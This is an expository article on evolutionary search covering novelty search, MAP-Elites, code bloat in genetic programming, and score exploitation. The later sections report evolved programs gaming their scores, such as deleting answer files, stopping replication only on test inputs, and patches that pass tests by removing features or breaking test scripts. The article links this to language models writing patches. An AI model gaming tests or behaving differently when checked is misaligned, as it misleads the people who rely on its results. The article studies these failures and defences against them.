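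The novelty measure that succeeded in the maze also relied on knowledge of the task, because the goal was a place and the experimenters chose to compare places. Someone who doesn't know which differences matter can't choose a measure this way. Lehman and Stanley also concede that novelty search may not work for some tasks, such as classifying patterns, without artificial constraints.

Novelty search also does not reward refining a solution once it has found one. Lehman and Stanley suggest using the ordinary score for that final stage, or rewarding novelty and the score together. When Mouret repeated the maze experiment in 2009 with a different algorithm, novelty alone found solutions fastest, but combining it with the score gave more exact ones.

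### Keeping the best of each kind

Quality-diversity algorithms combine the two by making candidates compete only with others that behave similarly. The most popular, MAP-Elites, was published by Mouret and Clune in 2015. The experimenter divides the possible behaviours into cells. For a walking robot, a cell might contain all gaits in which each leg touches the ground for a certain share of the time. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

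1. Pick a stored candidate at random and mutate it.
2. Find the cell that matches the child's behaviour.
3. Store the child if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the candidate there.

On the 100-bit trap, suppose there is one cell for each number of ones, from 0 to 100. A new string with more ones than any stored so far falls in an empty cell, so the algorithm keeps it however low its score. The last cell can hold only the optimum, the string of 100 ones. If the search starts with at least one string that has 50 ones, it needs at most about 125,000 evaluations on average to reach the optimum, instead of tens of billions. In *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms* (2023), Bossek and Sudholt used this kind of argument to bound the time MAP-Elites needs to fill every cell, however the strings are scored.

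The example works because the cells happen to suit the problem. Suppose instead that each block had its own secret best pattern, and that any other pattern scored higher the fewer bits it shared with the best one. The trap would be just as hard for mutation, but the best string would probably have about 50 ones. It would then share its cell with about $10^{29}$ other strings, and survival within that cell would still depend on the same deceptive score.

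Qian, Xue and Wang (2024), in *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization*, proved that MAP-Elites can have an advantage on two well-known problem classes over a (μ+1) algorithm, which replaces the worst member of its population whenever a child is better. Both algorithms used the same mutation and could hold the same number of candidates, so they differed only in which candidates competed with each other.

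One class is set cover. Given a collection of sets, each with a cost, the task is to choose the cheapest selection that together contains every element. In one example, one set contains all $m$ elements but costs $2^{m+1}$, and $m$ other sets contain one element each and cost 1. With 20 elements, the large set costs about two million and the 20 small ones cost 20 in total. A search that holds only the large set can improve only by dropping it and adding all the small ones in a single mutation. Adding a small set on its own raises the cost, and dropping the large one leaves elements uncovered, which the score penalizes heavily.

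MAP-Elites used the number of covered elements as its behaviour, so it stored the cheapest selection found for each number. It could start from an empty selection and add one small set at a time, because an incomplete selection never had to compete with a complete one. Qian and colleagues proved that, on any set cover problem, it finds a selection costing at most $\ln m + 1$ times the minimum in an expected time of

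$$O\big(mn(m + \log n + \log(w_{\max}/w_{\min}))\big),$$

where $n$ is the number of sets and $w_{\max}$ and $w_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest costs. With 20 elements, that factor is about 4. On the example, the (μ+1) algorithm needs exponential expected time to find anything better than the large set alone, which costs about 100,000 times the minimum.

In the second class of problems, the goal is to choose the most valuable set of at most $k$ items out of $n$ when each addition brings diminishing returns, as with sensors whose ranges overlap. MAP-Elites, which grouped the sets by size, reaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible value in an expected time of $O(n^2(\log n + k))$. No polynomial-time method can guarantee a larger fraction. On one instance, the (μ+1) algorithm needs exponential expected time to get much beyond half of the best value.

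The proofs show that the average running time is exponential, but they don't establish that a typical run fails. They rely on an extremely unlikely start in which the whole population becomes trapped, and escaping takes so long that this case alone makes the average exponential. In the set cover example, a typical run probably does fail, because about half of all random selections include the large set. These beat every incomplete selection and soon take over the population. Few of them contain nearly all the small sets, and the algorithm then removes the small sets they do have because each one adds to the cost.

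In both proofs, Qian and colleagues show that MAP-Elites follows the steps of a known greedy algorithm, which adds the most worthwhile item at each stage and already guarantees the same ratio. They chose cells that correspond to that algorithm's stages. For a problem without a known greedy method, an experimenter would have to guess which cells preserve the useful intermediate steps.

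## Why do evolved programs grow without getting better?

Genetic programming usually starts from small random programs, which have to grow before they can solve anything difficult. In the early 1990s, researchers noticed that the programs often kept growing rapidly with no matching improvement in fitness, a problem called bloat. Bloat makes programs slower to run and harder to read. It can also slow the search because mutating code that never runs doesn't change what a program does, as *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018) notes.

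Bloat doesn't require error in the score, as the first section's example of $x \cdot x$ and $x \cdot x + (y-y)$ showed. The puzzle is why selection on a score that ignores length should favour longer programs.

### The artificial ant

In *Fitness Causes Bloat*, Langdon and Poli (1997) studied programs that steer a simulated ant along the Santa Fe trail, a twisting line of 89 food pellets on a 32-by-32 grid. A program can move the ant forward, turn it left or right, check for food ahead, and run two or three actions in sequence. Its fitness is the number of pellets the ant eats.

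They compared runs that selected programs by fitness with runs that did not, and concluded that selection causes the growth. Walter Tackett had reached a similar conclusion in 1994. According to *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024), he found that average growth was proportional to selection pressure and that programs did not bloat when the algorithm ignored fitness.

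### Growth as a covariance

Most research on bloat represents a program as a tree. The root is the final operation, and the branches below it supply its inputs. Subtree crossover replaces a random branch of one parent with a random branch from another. If parents of 10 and 20 nodes exchange branches of 3 and 8 nodes, both children have 15 nodes, and the total is still 30. Crossover therefore leaves the mean size unchanged on average, so any steady growth must come from the choice of parents.

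Suppose program $i$ has size $\ell_i$ and fitness $f_i$, and there are $N$ programs with mean size $\bar\ell$ and mean fitness $\bar f$. Fitness-proportionate selection (the roulette wheel) chooses program $i$ with probability $f_i/(N\bar f)$. The expected size of a parent is therefore

$$\sum_i \ell_i\,\frac{f_i}{N\bar f} = \frac{\bar\ell\,\bar f + \text{Cov}(\ell,f)}{\bar f},$$

because the average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance. Subtracting the current mean size gives the expected growth in one generation:

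$$E[\Delta\bar\ell] = \frac{\text{Cov}(\ell,f)}{\bar f}.$$

For example, take four programs of sizes 10, 20, 30 and 40 with fitness 5, 6, 8 and 9. The mean fitness is 7 and the covariance is 17.5, so the mean size should grow by 17.5/7 = 2.5 nodes, from 25 to 27.5. The formula also covers tournaments if one replaces fitness with the expected number of times the algorithm chooses each program.

This is a special case of a theorem that George Price published in 1970 about how selection changes any inherited trait. *Fruit of Preterition*, a blog essay on the theorem, accepts the common criticism that it is a tautology but argues that a tautology can still organize one's thinking. Here the theorem rules out some explanations of growth, because under subtree crossover, programs can't keep growing unless the algorithm chooses larger programs as parents more often than smaller ones.

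In the example, larger programs really are better, so the growth isn't bloat. A bloating population usually contains many programs of different sizes that are equally good. The covariance between size and fitness must then come from the bad programs, which have to be smaller than average. Three of the main theories of bloat give different reasons why bad programs would be smaller.

### Why the failures are small

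One explanation is that inactive code protects a program's offspring. Suppose two programs behave identically and each have 100 active nodes, but one has 200 nodes in total and the other 1,000. If crossover cuts at a random node and every cut in active code ruins the child, half the shorter program's children survive intact, compared with 90% of the longer one's. The longer program therefore produces 1.8 times as many intact children, although both programs have the same score. Most of the ruined children come from the shorter program, so they tend to be small.

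*The Struggle for Existence* (2023) isolated this effect in a population of simulated organisms, each controlled by a list of instructions. A very short program dominated at first, but after 20,000 generations, longer programs that executed the same instructions replaced it. In that run, mutation changed at most one instruction per program, so extra, unexecuted instructions made a harmful change less likely. When each instruction instead had its own chance of mutating, long programs had no advantage, because with a mutation rate $u$ per instruction, $A$ active instructions all remain unchanged with probability $(1-u)^A$, regardless of how much inactive code the program contains.

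A second explanation, removal bias, concerns the size of the branch that crossover removes. Inactive code tends to sit in small branches low in the tree. A child is most likely to keep its parent's fitness if crossover removed a small branch, but the branch inserted in its place is of average size. If harmless cuts remove 3 nodes on average and insertions add 5, the undamaged children are on average 2 nodes larger than their parents, while most of the damaged ones are smaller.

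Terence Soule and Robert Heckendorn tested both the protection and removal bias theories in *An Analysis of the Causes of Code Growth in Genetic Programming* (2002). They added mutations that change a single node, which can't lengthen a program directly, and found that programs grew more. Protection explains this well, because inactive code is more useful when there is more damage to avoid. As removal bias predicts, fitness also tended to fall more when crossover removed a larger branch, while the size of the inserted branch mattered much less. The experiments therefore supported both theories, which are compatible.

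Stephen Dignum and Riccardo Poli later proposed crossover bias, a theory that explains growth without relying on inactive code. Crossover preserves the mean program size but produces many tiny programs and a few very large ones. For example, take two trees that each have a root and two leaves. If crossover picks each cut at random, the child has one node with probability 2/9, three nodes with probability 5/9, and five nodes with probability 2/9, so the mean is still 3. If single-node programs are useless and all the others are equally good, the parents of the next generation have an average of 3.57 nodes, so programs have grown by 19% without improving. Crossover then makes more tiny programs, selection rejects them again, and the growth continues.

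Dignum and Poli derived the distribution of program sizes that repeated crossover produces when every program has the same fitness, and checked it by experiment. Their theory led to operator equalisation, a method that controls how many programs of each size the population may hold. Runs that use it are almost free of bloat, but this only weakly supports the theory, because directly controlling program sizes should limit growth whatever causes it.

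### More long programs than short ones

Langdon and Poli offered a simpler explanation for program growth in the artificial ant problem. Once a search has found a good program, most of its later successes only match that program's score. There are many more long programs than short ones with any given behaviour, so an unbiased search will find longer ones more often.

Langdon counted about $4\times10^{35}$ possible ant programs with 50 nodes and $8\times10^{73}$ with 100. Solutions become rarer only slowly as programs get longer. Random search needs to try about 2.7 million programs of length 50 to find one that solves the trail, and about 4.7 million of length 500. Long solutions therefore vastly outnumber short ones.

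The abundance of long programs can't by itself make programs grow under subtree crossover, which leaves the mean size unchanged unless selection favours larger programs. Soule and Heckendorn, who called this explanation drift, also thought their results counted against it. The explanation works better for mutation, which can add code without removing an equal amount elsewhere. In later experiments on the ant problem, an unbiased mutation operator caused bloat. With a length-neutral operator, bloat disappeared in hill climbing and simulated annealing, which work on one program at a time, but populations still bloated. The abundance of long programs therefore seems to cause bloat in some algorithms, and competition between programs seems to be a separate cause.

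### What happens after thousands of generations

Most earlier experiments on bloat ran for a few hundred generations at most. Langdon (2017), in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, evolved programs for up to 100,000 generations, and some trees exceeded 100 million nodes. The task was the 6-multiplexer, in which two inputs form an address and the program must return whichever of the other four inputs that address selects. The main runs used 500 programs, tournaments of seven, and subtree crossover as the only source of variation.

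In a typical run, generation 312 was the first in which every program had a perfect score, but the program trees kept growing. One program at generation 400 had 15,495 nodes, of which 111 affected its output. One at generation 500 had 16,831 nodes, of which 141 affected its output, and this active code had hardly changed. By generation 4,000, the largest tree had 328,723 nodes, but the active code of the whole population fitted within 721 positions near the root.

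Much of the inactive code sat below what Langdon calls constants, which are branches whose output never changes. For example, if one input to an OR is always 1, the result is always 1, and the code that computes the other input has no effect. These branches were hard to break. Over 500 generations, 99.6% of crossovers changed only code below a constant, and about 0.4% of those lowered the child's fitness, compared with roughly 40% of the other crossovers.

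These runs also provide evidence for comparing the explanations. Langdon examined 6,695 children that had lost fitness although both parents had perfect scores. About half were smaller than the parent that supplied their root and 30% were larger, which fits removal bias. But this effect was small compared with that of the parent's own size. In 90% of cases, that parent was smaller than average, as expected if large trees protect their offspring. Growth was also more common after generations with more failed programs. The distribution of sizes resembled the one that crossover alone should produce, but differed from it significantly.

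Once nearly every child was perfect, selection had little left to act on. The low score of a single failed program affects only about 14 of the 1,000 tournaments that choose parents. When no program fails, every program is equally likely to become a parent, and tree size rises and falls like a random walk. Langdon saw long declines as well as growth, some of them too steady to be chance, and could not find the cause.

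This suggests a rough limit to bloat. If a tree has $L$ nodes and $A$ of them are active, crossover hits active code with probability about $A/L$. In a population of $M$ programs, this happens about $MA/L$ times per generation. When $L$ exceeds $MA$, the average is less than one hit per generation, and the pressure to grow largely disappears. If the random walk makes the trees much smaller, failures return and the trees start to grow again.

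With $M = 500$ programs and an average of $A = 497$ active nodes, the estimated limit $MA$ is about 250,000 nodes. Langdon tested this with ten runs of 50 programs and no size limit, for which the same estimate gives about 25,000. The median of the mean tree size was 42,507, which is reasonably close. But the largest tree in each run had between 3.6 million and 115 million nodes, so $MA$ describes where sizes tend to settle, and individual trees can grow much larger. $MA$ is also far too high to help an engineer who wants a short program.

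### Limits and penalties

The simplest remedy is to limit program size or depth. In a common version, the algorithm discards any child that exceeds the limit and copies a parent instead. But parents close to the limit produce oversized children most often, so the algorithm copies them most often, and the population fills with programs just under the limit. The algorithm can avoid this by giving oversized children a fitness of zero or by repeating the crossover. The engineer must still guess how large a solution needs to be. One rule of thumb is to estimate the smallest possible solution and add 50 to 200%.

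Parsimony pressure instead subtracts a penalty for size, so that the algorithm selects on $f - c\,\ell$. The difficulty is choosing $c$. If it is too small, programs still bloat, and if it is too large, evolution produces tiny programs that do nothing useful. Poli and Nicholas McPhee derived a value from the growth formula. Expected growth is zero when size has no covariance with the penalized score, and

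$$\text{Cov}(\ell,\,f-c\,\ell) = \text{Cov}(\ell,f) - c\,\text{Var}(\ell),$$

so the penalty that stops growth is

$$c = \frac{\text{Cov}(\ell,f)}{\text{Var}(\ell)}.$$

This is also the slope of the best straight-line prediction of fitness from size, so the penalty removes exactly the part of the score that size predicts. In the example with four programs, the variance of size is 125 and $c$ is 0.14.

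| Size | Fitness | Chance of selection | Penalized fitness | Chance with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 17.9% | 3.6 | 25.7% |
| 20 | 6 | 21.4% | 3.2 | 22.9% |
| 30 | 8 | 28.6% | 3.8 | 27.1% |
| 40 | 9 | 32.1% | 3.4 | 24.3% |

The expected size of a parent is now 25, the same as the current mean, so growth is zero. The algorithm must recalculate $c$ every generation because the covariance and variance change. The method can also steer size towards a target. On the 6-multiplexer, Poli and McPhee made the mean size follow a rising line and a sine wave over 500 generations.

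The table also shows that stopping growth removes nearly all the progress. Without the penalty, the expected fitness of a parent is 7.36, compared with a population mean of 7. With the penalty, it is 7.01. Size predicts fitness almost perfectly in this example, and the formula doesn't distinguish necessary growth from bloat. An engineer who expects solutions to be large can allow some growth. In the example, setting $c$ to 0.105 lets the mean size rise by one node per generation.

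Lexicographic parsimony pressure is gentler because it uses size only to break ties, favoring the shorter of two equally fit programs. It has no coefficient to set, and it never favors a worse program for being short. But it does nothing in the example above, where no two programs have the same fitness. It works better on tasks with few possible scores, such as those scored by the number of correct answers, than on tasks where almost every program has a slightly different error.

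### When a preference for short programs blocks progress

Even breaking ties in favor of smaller programs can make a problem unsolvable. In *Destructiveness of Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure and Alleviation by a Concatenation Crossover*, Kötzing, Lagodzinski and colleagues (2018) proved this for a simplified kind of program that is just a collection of symbols. Each of $n$ variables has a positive and a negative symbol. A variable earns a point if the program contains at least $c$ more of its positive symbols than of its negative ones, where $c$ is now a fixed whole number.

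Suppose $c$ is 2 and the program contains no symbols for some variable. The program needs two positive symbols to earn the point. Adding one makes the program longer without changing the score, so a search that prefers shorter programs rejects the addition. If the search can add only one symbol at a time, it never earns the point. Without the preference for shorter programs, the search can keep the first symbol until it happens to add the second.

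Kötzing and colleagues also found a problem on which the opposite happens. A variable earns a point if at least two thirds of its symbols are positive, with a small bonus for a larger lead. Because the bonus keeps rewarding extra symbols, a search without size control bloats and fails. The table compares the methods on these problems and on a third one without the bonus. "Solves" means the running time grows only polynomially with the number of variables.

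| A variable earns a point if | Search preferring short programs | Search ignoring length | Crossover, preferring short programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive symbols lead by at least $c$ | Fails | Solves, in experiments | Solves |
| Two thirds of its symbols are positive | Solves | Solves, but more slowly, in experiments | Solves |
| As above, with a bonus for a larger lead | Solves | Fails | Solves |

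The crossover in the last column joins two whole programs and then deletes symbols that contribute nothing. It succeeds because one program may already contain the complete group of symbols that the other lacks, so the search doesn't have to add them one at a time. Kötzing and colleagues acknowledge that this operator is far from the ones used in practice. The idea behind their negative result is more general, since code that does nothing yet can be part of a later improvement, and an algorithm that always removes such code may never complete that improvement.

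### Bloat is not overfitting

Bloat can occur without overfitting, in which a program matches the peculiarities of its training cases and does badly on new ones. Engineers often hope that keeping programs short will prevent both. In the multiplexer runs, overfitting was impossible because Langdon scored every program on all 64 possible combinations of the six inputs. Even so, more than 99% of the code in the programs from generations 400 and 500 did nothing.

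Overfitting can also occur without bloat. The formula $a\sin(bx)$ is very short, but with a suitable value of $b$ its curve can pass close to almost any set of training points with values between $-a$ and $a$. The curve would oscillate wildly between those points and would be useless for predicting new ones.

Leonardo Vanneschi, Mauro Castelli and Sara Silva (2010) proposed separate measures in *Measuring Bloat, Overfitting and Functional Complexity in Genetic Programming*. They started from earlier findings that eliminating bloat doesn't necessarily eliminate overfitting, or the reverse. Their measure of bloat divides the relative growth in mean size since the first generation by the relative reduction in mean error:

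$$\text{bloat} = \frac{(\text{size now} - \text{initial size})/\text{initial size}}{(\text{initial error} - \text{error now})/\text{initial error}}.$$

If programs grow from 20 nodes to 100 while their error falls from 10 to 5, the measure is $4/0.5 = 8$. If they then double to 200 nodes and the error falls only to 4.9, the measure rises to about 18.

They measured overfitting as the gap between the best program's error on held-out cases and its error on training cases, minus the same gap at the point in the run when the held-out error was lowest. Suppose the held-out error was lowest at 6, when the training error was 5. If the training error later falls to 3 while the held-out error rises to 8, the gap has grown from 1 to 5, and the measure is 4. The calculation doesn't use program size. Their third measure, functional complexity, describes how irregular a program's output is, so $x \cdot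 x$ and a bloated version of it have the same complexity. They tried the measures on one artificial function and two real prediction problems, which shows that the measures are usable but doesn't establish how the three quantities are related in general.

Limiting size can still reduce overfitting when the extra code is active and fits noise in the training data. Removing inactive code saves computation but doesn't change the program's predictions.

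## How has evolution exploited errors in its score?

Score exploitation, which machine-learning researchers call reward hacking, occurs when a gap or error in the score lets a candidate do well without doing what the experimenter wanted. Deception and bloat, by contrast, can occur even when the score is correct.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects first-hand accounts of surprising results from researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated organisms. Many describe evolution exploiting its score, and the faults that allowed this vary widely.

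### Six cases

Peter Krcah tried two scores for evolving simulated creatures that jump. Both measured height accurately, but creatures could score well on either without jumping. The first score was the greatest height reached by a creature's centre of gravity. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but some produced tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored the greatest height reached by the block that had started lowest, so a motionless tower would gain nothing from being tall. Some of the new winners were long thin poles with a few large blocks on top, which toppled head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air. These scored almost ten times higher than real jumpers.

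Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier. A simulator gave high scores for low mechanical stress. Almost at once, the run produced nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. An error in the simulator made numbers too large to store roll over to zero, so it could record no force when a controller braked with enormous force.

Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune tried to evolve neural networks that learn from experience which objects are food and which are poison. They changed which objects were edible in every generation so that evolution couldn't build the answer in. Networks evolved that did well with almost no connections, ignoring most of their sensor input. The experimenters had always presented food and poison alternately, so a network needed only to do the opposite of whatever had last earned a reward.

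One student entry in a class tournament of five-in-a-row on an infinite board was an evolved network. The measure of success was games won. The network evolved to open with a move extremely far from the centre. Opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include that move, ran out of memory and forfeited.

Another team evolved repairs to a faulty program, scoring each candidate by how closely its output matched the correct output stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores although they were plainly still broken. One of them had deleted the files when it ran, and the scoring code gave full marks when there was nothing to compare against. The first section's formula doesn't cover this case because it treats the systematic error $b(x)$ as depending only on the candidate $x$, whereas here one candidate changed the error for all the others.

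Charles Ofria studied digital organisms, short programs that copy themselves and compete to survive, and wanted to prevent them from evolving to replicate faster. After every mutation, the system measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed constant for a while and then rose. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs.

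Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates still rose, because organisms now performed the tasks that sped up replication only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could replicate faster afterwards.

### Why no intent is needed

Two mutations could plausibly explain why Ofria's organisms look as if they recognized a test and hid their abilities. The first makes an organism stop replicating on the test's inputs. It passes the test because it replicates no faster than its parent there, and it still replicates normally in the main population, where the inputs differ. The second mutation speeds up replication in one of its descendants. That descendant also passes, because it and its parent both score zero in the test. The test deletes every faster mutant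 except those from lineages that already stop replicating on its inputs, so it selects for stopping.

Evolution can exploit even rare errors in its score. Suppose one mutation in 100,000 triggers an error that gives a perfect score. A population of 500 makes 100,000 evaluations in 200 generations, so the error turns up at least once in 63% of runs that long. If parents are chosen in tournaments of seven, a candidate with the highest score wins every tournament it enters, about seven per generation. If its copies stay intact, they make up nearly the whole population after four generations. The algorithm only has to rank the scores for this to happen, so it needs no model of the evaluator.

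Evolutionary search uses no knowledge of the subject, so it is also more likely to try candidates that an expert would never consider. William Punch and a group of physicists used it to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, with a well-tested energy model as the score. The algorithm placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected the model, and the next run returned arrangements that violated another physical law. No chemist would have proposed either kind of arrangement, which is probably why the model did not exclude them.

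### What anecdotes leave out

These stories show that exploitation happens, but not how often. Lehman and colleagues invited anecdotes through mailing lists and chose 32 from 90 submissions, which favours memorable cases. Nobody counted the runs in which nothing strange occurred. Some of the 32 describe valid solutions that the experimenters hadn't expected, rather than faults in a score.

Anecdotes also undercount exploits. Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers usually fix the fault, repeat the experiment and publish only the final version. Exploits that nobody notices do the most harm, and they can't become anecdotes. Measuring the rate requires a large set of accepted solutions and an independent way to check each one, and researchers in automated program repair have both.

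### How GenProg repairs a program

GenProg is a genetic programming system that fixes bugs. As Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues explain in *GenProg*, it needs no formal description of what the program should do, because a test suite stands in for one. At least one test fails and exposes the bug, while the tests that pass represent behaviour to preserve. The system then works as follows:

1. Run the tests and note which statements the failing ones execute, since the bug is probably there.
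2. Create a population of random patches. Each patch deletes code or copies in code from elsewhere in the same program.
3. Apply each patch, run the tests, and score the patch by a weighted count of the tests passed.
4. Select among the patches, recombine and mutate them, and repeat until one passes every test or time runs out.
5. Remove any edits that the successful patch doesn't need.

In one early test run, GenProg tried to repair a faulty sorting program. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order, and GenProg produced a program that passed by always returning an empty list, which contains nothing out of order.

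*A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, 2012) reported that GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 bugs for about $8 each. The bugs came from eight open-source programs that together had 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests, according to SIGEVO's *Bronze Award, 2012 Humies, Scalable Human-Competitive Software Repair* (2014).

### How many of the patches were correct?

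Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, checked the patches one by one. They ran each patched program on the inputs of its own test suite and compared the outputs with the correct ones, then judged whether each patch that passed had removed the bug. Of GenProg's 414 patches, 110 gave correct outputs on their own tests, and 5 of those were correct.

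They did the same for two related tools. They also built a deliberately crude tool, Kali, which can only remove functionality, for example by deleting a statement or making a function return early. The table counts bugs rather than patches because a tool may produce several patches for one bug.

| Tool | Method | Bugs reported as fixed | Bugs with a patch that passes its own tests | Bugs with a correct patch |
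|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | Genetic programming | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | Random search | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | Deterministic search | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | Removing functionality | none before this study | 27 of 105 | 3 |

Most of the drop from 55 to 18 came from faults in the code that ran the tests. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited without reporting an error, not that the image was correct. For the programming language PHP, the test script was written in PHP, and the system ran it on the patched version. A patch could break the script meant to test it, and a crash counted as a pass. GenProg had reported fixes for 28 PHP bugs, but only 5 of those bugs had a patch that actually passed the tests.

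The drop from 18 to 2 has a different cause. These patches did pass their tests, but 104 of the 110 each amounted to a single removal of functionality. Typically, only one test used the faulty feature, and the patch disabled that feature. In one libtiff bug, a check against oversized numbers rejected valid input. The tests included the valid input but no oversized numbers, so the patch passed by removing the check. This reopened a security hole that let an attacker run code remotely.

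Deleting code is sometimes the right fix, and the developers had fixed some of the bugs that way. But Kali fixed at least as many bugs as GenProg while searching fewer than 1,700 patches per bug, compared with tens of thousands for the older systems. On this benchmark, evolutionary search did no better than a search for code to delete.

Qi and colleagues were developing rival repair tools, so they had a reason to judge GenProg harshly. Their verdicts are still hard to dispute, because they supplied a failing test for every patch they analysed and judged wrong, and GenProg's own developers had chosen the 105 bugs. Qi and colleagues also found that 36 of the 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes to the program's behaviour, which made the benchmark unfair to GenProg because there was nothing to repair. GenProg correctly patched one of the other 69.

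### Scoring patches on tests they never saw

Judging patches by hand is slow and open to dispute. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) used a second test suite instead. They collected 998 faulty programs that students submitted for six assignments in an introductory C course. Each assignment had two test suites. The instructor wrote one from the specification. A tool generated the other, with some tests added by hand, to exercise every branch of a model solution.

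Researchers gave the program-repair tool GenProg the instructor's tests, or random subsets of them, and held back a separate set of generated tests. GenProg found a patch that passed every test it was given in 25.9% of 62,240 attempts, which covered 778 programs, four sizes of test suite and 20 random seeds. Of these patches, the median passed 75% of the held-out tests, and the mean was 68.7%. Patches from RSRepair, then called TrpAutoRepair, had the same median and a mean of 72.1%. When a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were about as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them.

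One student's program for an assignment to find the median of three numbers failed one of six generated tests and one of the instructor's seven. When GenProg worked from the generated tests, one of its patches made the program return the third number whenever the second was smaller than the first. If the three numbers are different, that rule is right for only one of the three orders it applies to. But only one generated test had a second number smaller than the first, and its numbers were 2, 0 and 1, so the third happened to be the median and the patched program passed all six. On the instructor's tests, the patch fixed the one that had failed but broke two others.

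Smith and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the problem. Trimming patches to their essential edits made no difference, which fits the earlier evidence that short programs can overfit too. They also chose each output by a vote among the patches from up to 20 runs on the same bug. This didn't significantly improve GenProg's results, so the patches largely shared the same errors.

The students' own corrections also overfitted, and the difference between them and the tools' corrections was not statistically significant. The programs were tiny, with model solutions of 13 to 24 lines, so the 75% figure is a poor guide to large software.

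Later work on larger programs found the same kind of failure at different rates. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018) describes three tools, one of them a Java version of GenProg, that produced 84 patches for 47 of 224 bugs. By manual analysis, 11 of the patches were correct, 61 were wrong and 12 needed expert knowledge to judge. *High-Quality Automated Program Repair* (2021) tested four tools on 357 Java bugs, and between 13.8% and 41.6% of their patches passed an entire independent test suite. For C programs, *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) cites a study of two benchmarks in which 73% to 81% of patches overfitted.

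The overfitting comes from accepting any patch that passes an incomplete set of tests, not from evolution itself. RSRepair searches at random, AE is deterministic, and Lo and Le Goues found overfitting in tools that derive patches by logical analysis of the program. The same risk therefore applies when a language model writes the candidate patches.

### What makes exploitation likely?

Suppose a fraction $p$ of the candidates a search can reach are real solutions, and a fraction $q$ pass the tests without being solutions. If the search tries candidates at random and stops at the first one that passes, it ends with an exploit with probability

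$$\frac{q}{p+q}.$$

Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems*, came close to measuring this ratio. They ran two non-evolutionary tools of their own, SPR and Prophet, and kept searching after the first patch that passed. SPR's standard search, which ran for up to 12 hours per bug, found 197 passing patches for PHP, of which 15 were correct, and 2,558 for the other programs, of which 8 were correct. A random choice among the passing patches would be wrong about 92% of the time on PHP and 99.7% of the time elsewhere.

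Long and Rinard attribute the difference to PHP's test suite, which has 8,471 tests, while no other program in the benchmark has more than 773. Smith and colleagues also found that patches did better on held-out tests when the tools had used more of the instructor's tests. But in *High-Quality Automated Program Repair*, the size of the test suite had an extremely small effect, and suites that covered more of the code were associated with slightly worse patches. The number of tests may be a poor measure of how well a suite prevents exploits. A new test excludes only the exploits it catches, so a thousand more tests of well-tested features would not protect a feature that only one test uses.

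Exploitation also becomes more likely when the intended solution is hard to reach, because $p$ is then small. Qi and colleagues repaired the faulty test scripts, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added tests for those, it produced none. A likely reason is that GenProg can only delete and copy existing code, and for most of these bugs no such edit is a correct repair. If $p$ is zero, every perfect score is an exploit, so better tests can reject wrong patches but can't help the search find a correct one.

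Giving the search more freedom increases $q$ as well as $p$. Long and Rinard let their tools edit ten times as many places in each program and use more kinds of edit. The table covers the 24 bugs for which the larger search space contained a correct patch.

| Tool and search space | Bugs with a correct patch in the space | First passing patch correct | First passing patch wrong | None found in 12 hours |
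|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet, standard | 19 | 15 | 7 | 2 |
| Prophet, largest | 24 | 6 | 11 | 7 |
| SPR, standard | 19 | 11 | 10 | 3 |
| SPR, largest | 24 | 7 | 9 | 8 |

The larger space contained correct patches for five more bugs, yet both tools fixed fewer bugs. In some runs the tools used their time testing useless patches, and in others they found a wrong patch that passed the tests before they reached the correct one. Prophet's standard search still did far better than a random choice among passing patches would, because it first tried patches that resembled successful human repairs. Long and Rinard conclude that repair tools need information beyond the test suite.

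A larger search is more likely to find an exploit. If each random candidate has probability $q$ of being an exploit, a search of $n$ candidates finds at least one with probability $1-(1-q)^n$. When $q$ is one in a million, a thousand candidates will almost certainly contain none, while three million will contain at least one 95% of the time. GenProg stops once a candidate passes every test, so an exploit can't replace a real solution found first. Krcah's jumping creatures had no maximum score, and a toppling pole outscored every real jumper, so it would take over whenever it appeared, even in a population that had already evolved to jump.

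Measuring the winner again doesn't help, because a toppling pole earns its high score every time, and its offspring inherit the trick.

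## Which defences against score exploitation have worked?

Repeating a measurement can't expose an exploit, so a defence needs another source of evidence. Researchers have used test cases kept out of selection, trials on real robots, tests that evolve along with the candidates, and inspection of the winners.

### Held-out tests and early stopping

In genetic programming, the simplest defence is to keep some of the cases with known answers out of training. Dabhi and Chaudhary (2012), in *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions*, prefer dividing the data into three parts. The algorithm selects programs by their error on the training set. The experimenter uses the validation set to recognize overfitted programs and choose among the others, and the test set to estimate how well the chosen program will do on new data.

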